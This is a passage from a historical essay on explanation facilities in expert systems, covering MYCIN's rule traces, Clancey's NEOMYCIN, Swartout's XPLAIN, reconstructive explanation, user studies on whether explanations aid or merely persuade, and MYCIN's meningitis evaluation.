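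If a student asked why MYCIN considers alcoholism before steroids, the accurate answer would be that the alcoholic rule is number 535 and the steroids rule is number 543. Clancey called this order "fixed, but completely arbitrary". A student who asked about steroids first would not have been wrong, yet GUIDON was supposed to judge students by comparing them with MYCIN.

The order of conditions had a medical reason, so the builders could in principle have written it down without changing the program. The order of rules had no such reason, so a better explanation facility could not have found one, and any medical reason it gave would have been false, however plausible. The program would first have had to choose its questions for a reason before it could explain them both faithfully and usefully.

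### Rules as compiled knowledge

Clancey found that experts mostly had not formed such rules by condensing a full argument. People in the field often called the rules "compiled knowledge", which suggests that experts had done this, because a compiler turns code a programmer can read into a form that a machine can run quickly. When the group asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians very often couldn't. Others answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they normally went through.

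In Clancey's sense, a rule is compiled because it leaves out steps that are the same in every case. Tetracycline binds to growing teeth in every young child, so a doctor doesn't need to think about it each time. Some experts may have learnt only part of the underlying causal account, or none of it.

This complicates the complaint that MYCIN's rules left out the expert's reasoning. If a physician infers Diplococcus directly from alcoholism, a rule that does the same fairly records that physician's thinking. Clancey accepted the basic link between evidence and conclusion as psychologically valid. On this view, the causal explanation is additional knowledge, and a physician who gives it when asked is justifying the conclusion afterward. MYCIN's builders could not have obtained that explanation just by recording experts' reasoning more carefully.

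A justification can also be helpful without being true. Teachers long told medical students to picture bacteria eating glucose, to help them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biological research has discredited the picture, but low glucose is still a valid sign and the picture still helps students remember it. A program that offered this explanation would satisfy many of its users while teaching them something false.

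Clancey also considered rewriting the rules so that MYCIN would reason through the causal steps. Apart from any loss of efficiency, this was difficult because doctors cannot observe many of those steps. They often make the diagnosis first and then infer how the organism must have entered the body. The causal account was better suited to checking and defending a diagnosis than to finding one.

### NEOMYCIN: separating strategy from medicine

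Davis had already given MYCIN metarules, which are rules for choosing and ordering other rules. One metarule, for pelvic abscesses, favored trying rules that mention one family of bacteria before rules that mention another. But the reason for this order, to consider common causes first, appeared nowhere in the system. The medical rules also left out the reasons behind them.

Clancey and Letsinger responded with a new program, NEOMYCIN, which kept its strategy separate from its medical facts. The medical part included a taxonomy of diseases, causal links and everyday facts such as the one about age and alcohol. The strategy consisted of metarules that contained no medical terms. When two diagnoses under consideration differ in some feature, such as how far the disease has spread, one metarule has the program ask a question that would tell them apart.

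In a sample case, a four-year-old boy called Mike has double vision, a headache and a stiff neck. NEOMYCIN's hypotheses come to include both chronic meningitis and a brain abscess. Both are long-lasting infections of the nervous system, but an abscess is confined to one place, so the program asks whether Mike has neurological signs that point to one location. A student can apply the reason for this question to cases that have nothing to do with meningitis.

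The program could also state such reasons. In an example from Hasling and colleagues, NEOMYCIN asks whether a patient has been in hospital recently. When the user types WHY, it replies that it is rounding out its information with a general look at the patient's medical history, and that some useful general questions remain. MYCIN would have displayed a rule. NEOMYCIN's answer is still faithful, because the metarules controlled every question it asked. But Clancey and Letsinger improved the explanation by changing the reasoning, so the answer describes a different program and does not make MYCIN's own order of questions any easier to explain.

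Clancey reports that the rewriting took many hours of consultation with the people who had written the rules, to work out what the conditions were for. The strategy had to come from another source, because doctors did not search exhaustively as MYCIN did. In 1980 Clancey and Letsinger taped interviews and classes with Tim Beckett, a Stanford physician known as a good teacher. Beckett gave general advice, telling students to ask a few broad questions early and to avoid "leaving out the important things on top". Turning such material into a procedure was the hardest part of the design. By 1986, according to Clancey, the procedure had 75 metarules, grouped into 29 tasks, and used about 170 relations to connect them to the medical facts.

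Even then, the explanation program couldn't read the conditions of the metarules, which were in LISP, so the group translated them into a language based on formal logic. They also rewrote the interpreter that ran the metarules, but this made the program about ten times slower and too obscure to maintain. They went back to the old interpreter and kept only the translated conditions.

NEOMYCIN also had gaps. Its authors had not recorded why the metarules ran in the order they did, so the old complaint about MYCIN's rules now applied to NEOMYCIN's metarules. Clancey concedes that there is "apparently no end to this criticism". The project also gave less attention to support than to strategy and structure, which seemed limited enough to study thoroughly, whereas Clancey describes support explanations as a bottomless pit.

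### Second thoughts

*Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System"* (Clancey, 1993) revisits the analysis a decade later. As a newcomer, Clancey had labelled a printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows". He suggests in the later paper that "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know" would have been more accurate. The division into strategy, structure and support still seemed sound to him, but the idea of justification no longer did.

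The original analysis had treated support as objective documentation of why a rule is correct. By 1993 Clancey preferred to call it a design rationale, an account of why the builders chose this version of the rule and how earlier versions had failed in use. People can construct new arguments for or against a rule as circumstances change, so no single argument proves it correct. This is true even of the tetracycline rule. The chemistry is the same for every child, but whether to withhold the drug depends on how dangerous the infection is, which other drugs are available and how much people mind discoloured teeth. William Swartout's program XPLAIN had already taken a step in this direction by explaining medical advice from a record of decisions made while the advice program was being written.

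Clancey also described an alternative to building a tutor that taught MYCIN's rules. Clancey would have given the program to medical students and challenged them to find cases in the clinic where it failed, then to explain why.

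## Who used the explanations, and did they help?

MYCIN's builders certainly used its explanations. Clancey (2019) recalled in a talk that the group worked with the explanation system every day while refining its models of diseases and diagnosis. The builders were well placed to benefit because they knew what a rule was supposed to do, expected to find mistakes in it, and could correct it on the spot.

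The group also hoped that explanations would win over practising doctors. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* points out that doctors are morally and legally responsible for acting on a program's advice, so they need to understand it and may need persuading that it is right. The builders were also convinced that doctors had rejected earlier statistical programs largely because those programs couldn't explain their advice, but they had no proof. In *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, which looks back on the project, they admit that only a controlled study in a working clinic could have provided it, and that they had "depended on our intuitions".

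### What physicians said they wanted

In 1980 the group surveyed 146 physicians (Teach and Shortliffe, 1981, *An Analysis of Physicians’ Attitudes*). Of these, 85 had registered for a short Stanford course on computing in medicine and filled in the questionnaire before it began. The other 61 were the 41% who responded from a random sample of 149 Stanford faculty members and affiliated community doctors. Nearly half of the 146 had no experience with computers.

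Each physician rated 15 statements about what a consultation program should be able to do. The scale ran from −2 for strong disagreement to +2 for strong agreement. These are nine of the average ratings:

| The program should... | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Explain its decisions to physicians | 1.42 |
| Be available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| Show an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
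| Make tests and treatments more cost-efficient | 0.85 |
| Show common sense | 0.75 |
| Simulate physicians' thought processes | 0.64 |
| Never make an error in planning treatment | −0.25 |
| Never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| Become the standard for acceptable practice | −0.80 |

Doctors rated explanation the most important of the 15 statements. These ratings varied little with type of practice, years of experience or familiarity with computers. Half of those who took the course filled in the questionnaire again afterwards. Their average rating across all the statements had risen from 0.44 to 0.72, but the order of importance had not changed.

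Doctors in the survey were not asked to compare explanation with accuracy, so their answers don't show that they cared more about explanation. Both statements about accuracy set perfection as the standard, so a doctor who cared only that a program was right 95% of the time would have had to disagree with both.

Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians would accept a program as good as a human expert, provided it also explained itself and was easy to work with. They predicted that physicians would reject a program that gave advice dogmatically, however accurate it was. They may be right, but the survey could not test this because respondents were rating imaginary programs, not deciding whether to use a real one. Teach and Shortliffe also recommended that a program justify its advice in terms that are "understandable and persuasive", but an explanation can be persuasive without being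 understandable.

### MYCIN stayed in the laboratory, and ONCOCIN reached a clinic

MYCIN could explain its reasoning, yet it never entered routine use. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* gives mostly mundane reasons. A doctor who wanted advice had to find a terminal, log on and type answers to a series of questions, many of them about laboratory results that other Stanford computers already stored. When the machine was busy, a consultation could take half an hour to an hour. Most physicians also seemed satisfied with how they already chose antibiotics.

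MYCIN's builders had their own reasons for stopping work on it. Two of the project's medical experts were leaving Stanford, and money for extending the knowledge base was hard to find. The computer scientists had found weaknesses in MYCIN's design and preferred to work on them in a new system. By late 1978 MYCIN was only a demonstration program, and over the next five years new antibiotics made its knowledge of drugs obsolete.

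MYCIN's failure to reach the clinic is therefore weak evidence against explanation. Doctors who never log on never get as far as typing WHY.

The group designed its next program, ONCOCIN, to remove these obstacles. One goal was to show that a rule-based program with explanations could gain acceptance in a busy clinic (Shortliffe, Scott and colleagues, 1981, *An Expert System for Oncology Protocol Management*). ONCOCIN advised cancer specialists whose patients were enrolled in chemotherapy trials. Each trial followed a written protocol, often 40 to 60 pages long, and a major cancer centre might have 30 to 60 protocols in use. No doctor could remember all the details, so doctors clearly needed help.

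Stanford's oncology clinic began limited use of ONCOCIN in May 1981. Doctors learned the program in about half an hour and spent five to seven minutes at the terminal per visit instead of filling in a paper form. The screen imitated that form, with an extra area for explanations. When the doctor moved the cursor to a recommended drug dose, a brief justification automatically appeared in that area. The doctor could then accept the dose or change it.

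The physicians' recorded complaints and requests were mostly about things other than the program's explanations. They disliked being interrupted with extra questions and having to justify small changes to the recommended doses, such as those that let a patient take a more convenient size of pill. The developers responded by setting a range for each drug within which doctors could change the dose without giving a reason. The change that most clearly made the program more attractive was the addition of a small printer that produced a note of each visit, so doctors no longer had to spend time dictating one.

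ONCOCIN therefore showed that a clinic could use a program that gave explanations, at least for some patients and protocols. It is unclear how much the explanations contributed, because they appeared automatically, which left no requests to count, and the program also made the doctors' paperwork faster. A fair test would have compared ONCOCIN with an otherwise identical version that gave no explanations.

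### When people ask for explanations

Most experiments on users took place in the 1990s, and most involved accounting and finance rather than medicine. Dhaliwal observed in a 1993 thesis, *An experimental investigation of the use of explanations provided by knowledge-based systems*, that people had taken the need for explanations for granted since MYCIN, although there was still no evidence that users consulted them or benefited from them.

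Dhaliwal had 80 novices and experts use a financial-analysis program to make judgements. The program offered two kinds of explanation, and *The Use and Effects of Knowledge-Based System Explanations* sets out the learning theory behind them. "Feedforward" explanations come before the recommendation and describe how its inputs fit together. "Feedback" explanations come afterwards and concern the recommendation itself. Participants used feedback explanations significantly more. They also asked "why" and "how" questions much more often than questions about the program's strategy. Strategy was the part of MYCIN's reasoning that Clancey had worked hard to make explicit in NEOMYCIN.

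Participants also used more explanations when they partly agreed with the program than when they agreed with it very strongly or hardly at all. The low use among people who strongly agreed is a problem if explanations are meant to expose errors. A user who makes the same mistake as the program sees nothing odd and has no reason to ask for an explanation.

Later work is consistent with this. Gregor and Benbasat's *Explanations from intelligent systems* reviewed the experiments and concluded that people want explanations when something looks anomalous, when they want to learn, or when they need a particular piece of knowledge to take part in solving a problem. People who thought aloud while using a financial program likewise asked for explanations mainly to clear up output that seemed odd.

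*Explanations from knowledge-based systems and cooperative problem solving* (2001) describes a field experiment with 41 users of a working system for personal financial planning. Users consulted explanations more often when a task required them to solve a problem together with the program. The effect was stronger among those who had explored the explanations more fully during an earlier, guided stage.

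Even users with a reason to ask may not bother if asking takes effort. *An empirical investigation of the effect of variations in expert system explanation* (Everett, 1994) compared explanations that appeared automatically with ones users had to request, in a study of 260 students working on a manufacturing problem with a simulated expert system. The results suggested that even one extra keystroke could affect whether a user looked at an explanation, and MYCIN's WHY command took at least three keystrokes.

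Mao's *An experimental study of the use and effects of hypertext-based explanations* tested ease of access more directly, with 26 experienced professionals and 29 accounting students. One version of a financial program provided explanations through hypertext links, and the other used conventional text. Both novices and experts requested significantly more of the deeper explanations, which supplied background knowledge, when they had links. The hypertext version also led to significantly more accurate decisions. Because both versions contained the same information, the difference must have come from ease of access.

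Easy access also changed what people asked. "How" questions made up 42% of the requests for deeper explanations in the hypertext group, compared with about 28% in the other group. About 37% of the hypertext group's requests for these explanations came while users were making a judgement rather than reading about a concept in the abstract. Experts favoured "how" explanations, while novices asked relatively more about reasons and strategy, so a single standard explanation would have served either experts or novices badly.

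A separate experiment with insolvency professionals found a similar split. The 82 less senior staff made more use of explanations given before the recommendation, while the 64 partners and managers made more use of those given after it. Darlington (2008), in *Using Explanation Facilities in Healthcare Expert Systems*, cites Mao and Benbasat's view that explanations had not appealed to users because they were hard to understand and were not adapted to different people's needs.

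Newer methods have the same difficulty. Interviewers recently showed clinicians an AI system for the early detection of cachexia, a wasting condition, along with a breakdown of the factors behind its output. Most considered explainability essential, but only the nuclear medicine specialists, a minority who did not see patients, said they could make meaningful use of the explanation.

### Agreement is not the same as catching errors

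Explanations made an expert system's advice more acceptable to auditors. Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, had 20 practising auditors evaluate the output of a simulated expert system. They compared the three kinds of explanation that had come out of the work on MYCIN: a trace of the reasoning, a justification for it and an account of the strategy. Justification shifted the auditors' attitudes most.

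This finding supports Clancey's complaint that a trace leaves out what readers most want to know. But Ye and Johnson measured changes in users' beliefs about the program's conclusions, and they expected their result to hold in fields where people cannot easily check whether a decision is right. A convincing justification for a wrong conclusion is especially dangerous there, because users have little else to judge it by.

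When the program gave justifications, Everett's students also rated it more highly on nearly everything, including ease of use. The justifications did not make the program easier to use, so the students' good opinion of the explanations probably raised their ratings of the rest of the system. That makes it hard to treat the ratings as a careful judgement of whether the advice was sound.

Having explanations available made the insolvency professionals more likely to follow the system's recommendation. Among the senior professionals, those who consulted more explanations after seeing the recommendation also followed it more. They may have checked the reasoning for weak points and found it good, or they may simply have found it reassuring. We can't tell which from how closely they followed the advice.

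Suppose, for example, that a program answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. A user accepts some answers and reverses the others. Since each question has only two possible answers, reversing a wrong one makes it right.

| User's behaviour | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Total accepted | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60 | 10 | 70 | 70 |
| Explanation exposes errors | 74 | 6 | 80 | 88 |
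| Explanation only persuades | 64 | 16 | 80 | 68 |
| User accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 100 | 80 |

In both the second and third rows, the explanation raises acceptance from 70 to 80, so an experiment that measured only acceptance would show the same success in both cases. But the user accepts four fewer wrong answers than before in the second row and six more in the third.

A better final score doesn't prove that users checked the program's advice either. The user in the last row checks nothing and still does better than the user who had no explanation, because the program is more accurate than that user's own judgement. Dhaliwal found that greater use of feedback explanations improved the accuracy of people's decisions, and Mao found better decisions when explanations were easier to access. These benefits are real, but to find out whether the explanations helped people catch errors, an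 experimenter has to look separately at the cases in which the program was wrong.

People can't reliably judge which explanations help them. In Dhaliwal's experiment, feedback explanations improved accuracy but had no effect on how useful people thought the system was. Greater use of feedforward explanations went with higher ratings of usefulness but had no effect on accuracy, so a developer who relied on a satisfaction survey would have chosen them over the feedback explanations.

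The field study of financial planning has a different weakness, because users chose how many explanations to consult. Those who consulted more solved problems better, but this could be because the explanations helped them or because they were more diligent to begin with.

The clearest evidence that explanations can persuade people independently of the quality of the advice comes from a forecasting study. In *The effects of structural characteristics of explanations on use of a DSS*, Gönül, Önkal and Lawrence (2006) gave 116 business students graphs of 30 series of numbers and a forecast for the next value in each. (A DSS is a decision support system, which typically works from a mathematical model rather than from expert rules.) Every student received the same forecasts, and only the length (short or long) and confidence (weak or strong) of the explanations varied. The students then made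 their own final forecasts, and the experimenters treated a smaller change from the program's forecast as greater acceptance.

Long explanations and strongly confident ones made the students more willing to accept the forecast ranges, even though the forecasts were identical. The longer explanations gave the students more to consider, so their effect isn't necessarily irrational. Accepting a forecast because its explanation sounds confident is harder to defend, unless the confidence tracks how often the forecasts are right.

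Still, people sometimes need to accept more of a program's advice. Gönül and colleagues cite evidence that people who adjust the output of forecasting software often make it worse. In earlier experiments, students went on ignoring a program's good advice even when they had money at stake and could see the program outperforming them. An explanation that merely persuades would improve such users' results, but it would also make them less likely to reject the program's advice when it is wrong.

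### Do explanations from language models make people rely on wrong answers?

Experiments with language models have examined people's reliance on right and wrong answers separately. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), by Kim and colleagues, reports a controlled experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with a model's help. Adding an explanation made people rely more on the model's answers, both correct and incorrect. The older studies of agreement could not show the increased reliance on incorrect answers, which the persuasive explanation in the invented example illustrates.

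Users relied less on incorrect answers when sources were provided or when the explanation was inconsistent, for example because its statements contradicted each other. They could evidently notice some faults that were visible in the text, much as MYCIN's builders saw a rule that didn't belong when they read a trace. But a model that has learned to write smoothly may give a consistent explanation for a wrong answer, leaving users without this warning sign.

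In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues measured confidence rather than reliance by asking people to read a model's explanations and judge how likely its answers were to be correct. People overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the default explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Almost twenty years earlier, Gönül and colleagues had found much the same effect of length with explanations of forecasts.

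With language models, as with older systems, explanations make people more willing to accept advice, and part of that increase does not depend on whether the advice is right. Neither of the 2025 experiments tested whether the explanations were faithful, and readers could not tell. Even a faithful explanation could mislead them if it sounded more certain than the system's track record justified.

Steyvers and colleagues reduced the problem by rewording the explanations to express more or less certainty, in line with the model's internal confidence in each answer. People then estimated the model's accuracy more closely and were better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The rewording helped even though it revealed nothing more about how the model had reached its answers.

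## What replaced the rule trace, and why did the work stall?

The main fault of the rule trace was that it could show a program applying a rule but not why the rule was right. Researchers tried two very different ways to fix this. William Swartout, then at MIT, recorded how the program was written so that the explanation would follow the program more closely. Michael Wick and William Thompson had a second program compose the explanation afterwards, which let it follow the original program less closely. Neither approach became standard practice.

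### XPLAIN: recording how the program was written

Swartout's test case was the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, a program that Gorry and two colleagues had developed at MIT to help doctors set doses of digitalis. The drug strengthens and steadies the heartbeat, but an effective dose is close to a toxic one. Too much digitalis increases "automaticity", the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from its natural pacemaker, which can set off a dangerous rhythm called ventricular fibrillation. Low potassium or high calcium in the blood also increases automaticity, so the program lowered the dose for patients with either.

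In 1977 Swartout made this program explain itself by translating its code, and the record of each run, into English. Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, prints one such explanation for a patient with myxedema, a disease caused by an underactive thyroid. It states that the program took myxedema off a list of "degradable conditions" and set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67. Much of this was bookkeeping needed only to run the program. The explanation did not plainly state that the program would lower the dose, and it gave no reason for lowering it.

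Swartout compares such a program to a cook who can bake a cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. The program worked without the programmers' reasons, so they had no need to put those reasons in the code, but users wanted them. When medical students and fellows tried the Advisor in 1979, with Swartout answering their questions aloud, one asked why it recommended temporarily reducing the dose. The reason was that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis.

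Swartout's solution, XPLAIN, used an automatic programmer called the Writer to generate the advice program and keep a record of how it did so. The Writer drew on two bodies of knowledge, both supplied by people. The domain model held facts, such as that low potassium increases automaticity. The domain principles were general methods for putting such facts to use. One of them, slightly simplified, has three parts:

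- Goal: anticipate the toxicity of a drug.
- Rationale: look for any finding that can cause a dangerous change which too much of the drug can also cause.
- Method: if the patient has that finding, reduce the dose; otherwise, keep it the same.

The Writer broke the goal of administering digitalis into smaller goals, including anticipating toxicity. It then searched the domain model for facts that matched the rationale. Extra digitalis increases automaticity, which can lead to ventricular fibrillation. Low potassium also increases automaticity, so it was a match, as was high calcium. The Writer filled in the method once for each match, which produced two checks in the finished program.

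It also had to settle what the program should do for a patient with both problems. Another principle let it run the checks one after the other, so that such a patient gets two reductions, but only under certain conditions. Neither problem could be a cause of the other, or the program would reduce the dose twice when one reduction was enough. The two together had to be worse than either alone. Each reduction also had to multiply the dose by a factor below 1, because repeated subtraction could make the dose negative. In one of Swartout's examples, high calcium reduces a dose of 0.25 to 0.20:

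0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20

If low potassium had the same factor, a patient with both problems would get 0.16.

The Writer stored these steps in a tree, with the most general goal at the top and elementary operations at the bottom. When the finished program asks for the patient's potassium level and the doctor types "why?", the explanation routine finds the current step in the tree, then looks up the goal above it and the facts that matched. It replies that the program is anticipating digitalis toxicity and reduces the dose if potassium is low, because low potassium and extra digitalis both increase automaticity, which may lead to ventricular fibrillation. If the doctor asks "why?" again when the program next asks about calcium, the reply is shorter and draws the analogy with potassium. Bookkeeping steps were tagged so that explanations showed them to the program's maintainers but not to doctors.

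XPLAIN's explanations faithfully covered more than MYCIN's did. They gave the reasons a step was in the program as well as the fact that the program took it, and they were accurate because the Writer had used those reasons to produce the step. The developer still had to supply any numerical weights the Writer needed, so its record could justify reducing the dose but presumably not reducing it by exactly a fifth. The explanation routines also couldn't describe the conditions the Writer had checked, such as whether two heart problems add up, which a doctor might well ask about.

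Building the domain model exposed a mistake in the old Advisor, which had treated myxedema as a condition that makes patients more sensitive to digitalis, as low potassium does. Myxedema did not meet the Writer's requirement that effects be additive, so the developers went back to the medical literature. They found that myxedema slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys, causing the drug to accumulate, so it belonged in the calculation of how fast the body clears the drug. The old explanation had accurately reported the dose reduction for myxedema but gave no reason to question it.

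### The labour of building the model

Swartout rebuilt only part of the Advisor. The new version still lacked the routines for judging whether the drug was working, adjusting later doses, and calculating how fast the body clears the drug. Swartout expected adding them to take a fair amount of programming but pose no major conceptual difficulty.

Swartout originally planned to write the justifications by hand because he feared that automatic programming would be too hard. But once the knowledge was in a form good enough to explain the program, generating the program from it took little extra work. Most of the effort went into deciding how to represent the knowledge. Swartout also considered a system that worked back from finished code to the principles behind it. This would have needed just as much knowledge, and it might have found more than one set of principles that fit the same code.

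Swartout, Neches and Moore developed a successor to XPLAIN called Explainable Expert Systems. According to *Explaining reasoning* (Southwick, 1991), it addressed three weaknesses of XPLAIN: the meaning of its terms depended on context, it could answer only a few types of question, and it had no alternative when it failed to break a goal into smaller ones. In the new system, a knowledge engineer (someone who turns an expert's knowledge into a program) first built a model of the field that tied its terms to explicit concepts. The program writer could then restate a goal that it had failed to break down, and each type of question had its own strategy for answering. But this required people to write down even more before the program could give any advice.

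### Reconstructive explanation

Wick and Thompson (1989) argued that a good explanation often has to reorganise the program's reasoning substantially and add knowledge of the subject, so they treated explaining as a problem in its own right. Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, distinguishes the line of reasoning, which the expert system follows to reach its answer, from the line of explanation, which a separate process works out later. Human experts do something similar. They can't remember many details of how they solved a problem, so when someone asks, they combine what they remember with other knowledge, such as what they have read in textbooks. Wick suggests that this freedom to draw on other knowledge may be part of the reason people explain things so well.

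*A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems* (Lacave and Díez, 2004) outlines how REX, a prototype built by Wick and Thompson, worked. The expert system solved the problem and produced a set of clues about its reasoning. A filter selected which clues to pass to the explanation program, which searched its own knowledge of the subject for concepts that would justify them. A final component put the result into English.

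Southwick's example of a broken-down car illustrates the difference. A diagnostic program concludes that a clogged fuel filter made the engine die. Its rule trace would show that the engine spluttered and that spluttering points to the filter. A reconstructive program, given only the symptom and the conclusion, would search a separate model of how cars work and find that a clogged filter keeps petrol from reaching the carburettor, which starves the engine. Most drivers would prefer this explanation, although the program that made the diagnosis never considered the carburettor. XPLAIN could have given the same explanation only if the Writer had used the fact about the carburettor when it generated the diagnostic step.

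The drawback of the better explanation is that it no longer records what the program did. Suppose the diagnostic program had a bad rule that blamed the filter in every car more than ten years old. The reconstructive program would still explain the fault in terms of petrol and carburettors, and everything it said about cars would be true. The driver could use the explanation to check the answer, by taking out the filter and looking at it, but not to judge whether the program reasons well. A rule trace would have shown the bad rule.

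The less of the reasoning the filter passes on, the further the explanation can depart from it. An explanation that has to account for every step stays close to a trace. If the filter passes on only the symptoms and the answer, the explanation can connect them in any plausible way.

For the builders, this looseness was an advantage. Wick points out that if a program's method is too complicated for a user, the explanation can substitute a simpler one. Builders could then worry less about whether users could follow the method they chose, so the explanation would limit the program's performance less. Researchers have since revived this division of labour with language models, using a "translator" model to rewrite another model's solution for the reader. Wick also suggested using reconstruction to test rules that a program had learned from experience, because trying to justify a rule might reveal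 exceptions that the learning process had missed.

Swartout had also considered explanations that departed from the program's actual method, which he called "white lies". An older version of the Advisor reduced the dose by a fixed amount when the patient's potassium was below a threshold. A newer version used a sliding scale based on how low the potassium was, which is harder to understand. Swartout proposed describing the old method first and then explaining how the new one differed. XPLAIN couldn't do this, but the proposal at least included a correction, which Wick's account of reconstruction did not.

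### Why the work stalled

Gilbert (1989), in *Explanation and dialogue*, thought real progress was possible within a few years. Most participants at a 1993 workshop agreed that explanation deserved as much attention as problem-solving, and Wick, who reported on it, expected many results to follow. Yet about a decade later, Lacave and Díez found only isolated work, which people seldom used in practice. They judged that most expert systems of the time explained themselves even less well than MYCIN had. They give no count, so this is the opinion of two specialists who had reviewed the literature.

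The work stalled partly because the trace already served the people who built expert systems. Wick and Thompson's 1992 paper, *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, describes existing explanations as far better suited to engineers maintaining a system than to its end users. Gilbert's reason is that a trace shows rules applied to one case, and the reader has to work out which details mattered. An engineer who knows the rules can do this, but a typical user can't. To Wick, even XPLAIN's explanations seemed best suited to knowledge engineers.

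Many developers worked with a "shell", an expert system supplied without knowledge. Southwick reports that many commercial shells offered only minor variations on MYCIN's WHY and HOW. Intellicorp's KEE added sophisticated graphics for displaying the knowledge base and the inferences, but its explanations were of the same basic kind. Developers could debug their systems with these tools, so they probably felt little need for deeper explanations.

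End users did not press for more explanation either. Gilbert notes that explanations are common in conversations between people but seem rare when people use computers. This was true even in experiments where a hidden person played the computer, so a machine's inability to explain well can't be the only reason users didn't ask. They may have expected little from a computer, or found it odd to converse with one.

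A second cause was that someone had to write the justifications by hand. Southwick attributes the limits of commercial shells partly to the need for them to work in any field, since their designers had not provided a way to capture the extra knowledge that deeper explanations require. One classification lists 13 types of question that an expert should be able to answer, and WHY and HOW covered at most three of them. Users couldn't use them to find out which of two options was better, for example. Automatic programming did not remove this work, because people still had to supply XPLAIN's facts and principles, and reconstruction needed its own knowledge of the subject. Clancey had already had to do the same kind of work when he rewrote MYCIN's rules for NEOMYCIN.

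Some of this knowledge was reusable. Swartout expected most of the principles for anticipating sensitivity to digitalis to work for any drug, given a new domain model, which would have spread the work over several programs. But a program would give the same advice if its builder left the justifications out. Writing them did help correct the treatment of myxedema, but a builder couldn't count on such a benefit in advance. This cause of the stall has the best evidence, because builders ran into the problem with quite different designs.

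Researchers also never found a reliable way for a program to work out what a particular user wanted to know. In Southwick's example, a commuter who asks where the train leaves from may want the platform number, while a tourist may need directions to the station. Some programs sorted users into stereotypes, such as novice and expert, but Gilbert points out that a typical session gives too little information to support more than a few crude categories. Others tried to infer the user's plans, although people often don't have well-defined plans. Users might also learn which responses produced the style of explanation they liked, and the program would then model their attempts to steer it instead of their knowledge.

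A more promising approach was to let users ask follow-up questions. *A Reactive Approach to Explanation* (Moore and Swartout, 1989) describes a system that recorded the goals, plans and assumptions behind each explanation. It could use this record to interpret an ambiguous follow-up question or to elaborate on an explanation that the user had misunderstood. Lacave and Díez describe later systems that let users interrupt a mathematical proof or a tutorial on electronic circuits. These systems showed that such conversations were possible, but in 2004 Lacave and Díez still listed natural language and models of the user among the most promising subjects for future research. Language models now hold such conversations easily, but their answers are not based on a derivation like XPLAIN's.

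These problems all concern explanation itself. The move from hand-written rules to statistical methods was part of the wider decline of expert systems, and it would have hurt this research even if every explanation had been excellent. Lacave and Díez took up the subject while building Prostanet, a Bayesian network (a type of probabilistic model) for diagnosing prostate cancer. They found it "puzzling" that explanation methods for such networks had not addressed dialogue or adaptation to the user, which researchers on rule-based systems had already worked on. By 2019 the focus had moved further. Mueller and colleagues wrote their review for a US defence research programme on explainable AI, which concentrated on deep networks and machine learning.

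The move to statistics can't account for the whole stall, however. In 1991, when companies were still selling expert-system shells, Southwick described shells that offered little more than MYCIN's commands. Lacave and Díez compared MYCIN with later expert systems, so their complaint was about the quality of the explanations, not how few systems people were building.

The labour of writing knowledge by hand belongs to both groups of causes. People had to write the rules for every expert system, and XPLAIN and its successor improved explanations by requiring them to write justifications too. This labour probably helped drive the field towards statistics, because methods that learn from data avoid much of it.

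## Did having to explain make expert systems perform worse?

MYCIN had to reason in rules that it could show to a doctor, but this did not stop it from choosing antibiotics about as well as Stanford's specialists. It is less clear whether a program without this requirement would have done better, because nobody in the project appears to have built one and compared the two.

### MYCIN against the specialists

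In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) tested MYCIN on ten cases of meningitis, a disease for which doctors must often choose drugs before the laboratory has identified the cause. A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked picked difficult cases from a county hospital's records. The set had to include tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial meningitis. MYCIN and eight people at Stanford, ranging from faculty specialists to a medical student, prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The people could consult textbooks and take as long as they liked. The researchers added the treatment each patient actually received, which made ten prescriptions per case.

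Eight specialists from other institutions, who had all published on meningitis, then judged every prescription. They did not know who had written each one, or that one of the prescribers was a computer program. A prescription counted as acceptable if it was equivalent to the specialist's own or a reasonable alternative. Each prescriber received 80 ratings.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" | Cases (of 10) acceptable to most evaluators | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable cause |
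|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 62.5% | 5 | 1 |
| Fellow in infectious diseases | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists, on average | 55.5% | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

The evaluators saw only the prescriptions, in a standard format, so a persuasive explanation could not have raised MYCIN's score. MYCIN covered every cause without prescribing every drug. The county hospital's doctors also covered every cause, but they gave two or three drugs in eight of the cases, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough.

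MYCIN led the highest-rated specialist by two ratings out of 80. The statistical test showed that the ten prescribers were not all equally good, but the student's low score could largely explain that result. It is safer to say that MYCIN matched the specialists than that it beat them.

A prescriber's score also depends partly on who does the rating when experts disagree, so MYCIN's 65% doesn't mean that it was wrong 35% of the time. In a case of meningococcal meningitis, MYCIN prescribed penicillin, as did four of the evaluators. The other four wanted a second drug as well until the laboratory had identified the organism, and they rated MYCIN's choice unacceptable.

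Measuring the capability tax, however, requires comparing MYCIN with the best program Stanford could have built that didn't have to explain itself, rather than with doctors. That program might have scored 80%, or it might have scored less than MYCIN.

### How explanation affected the design

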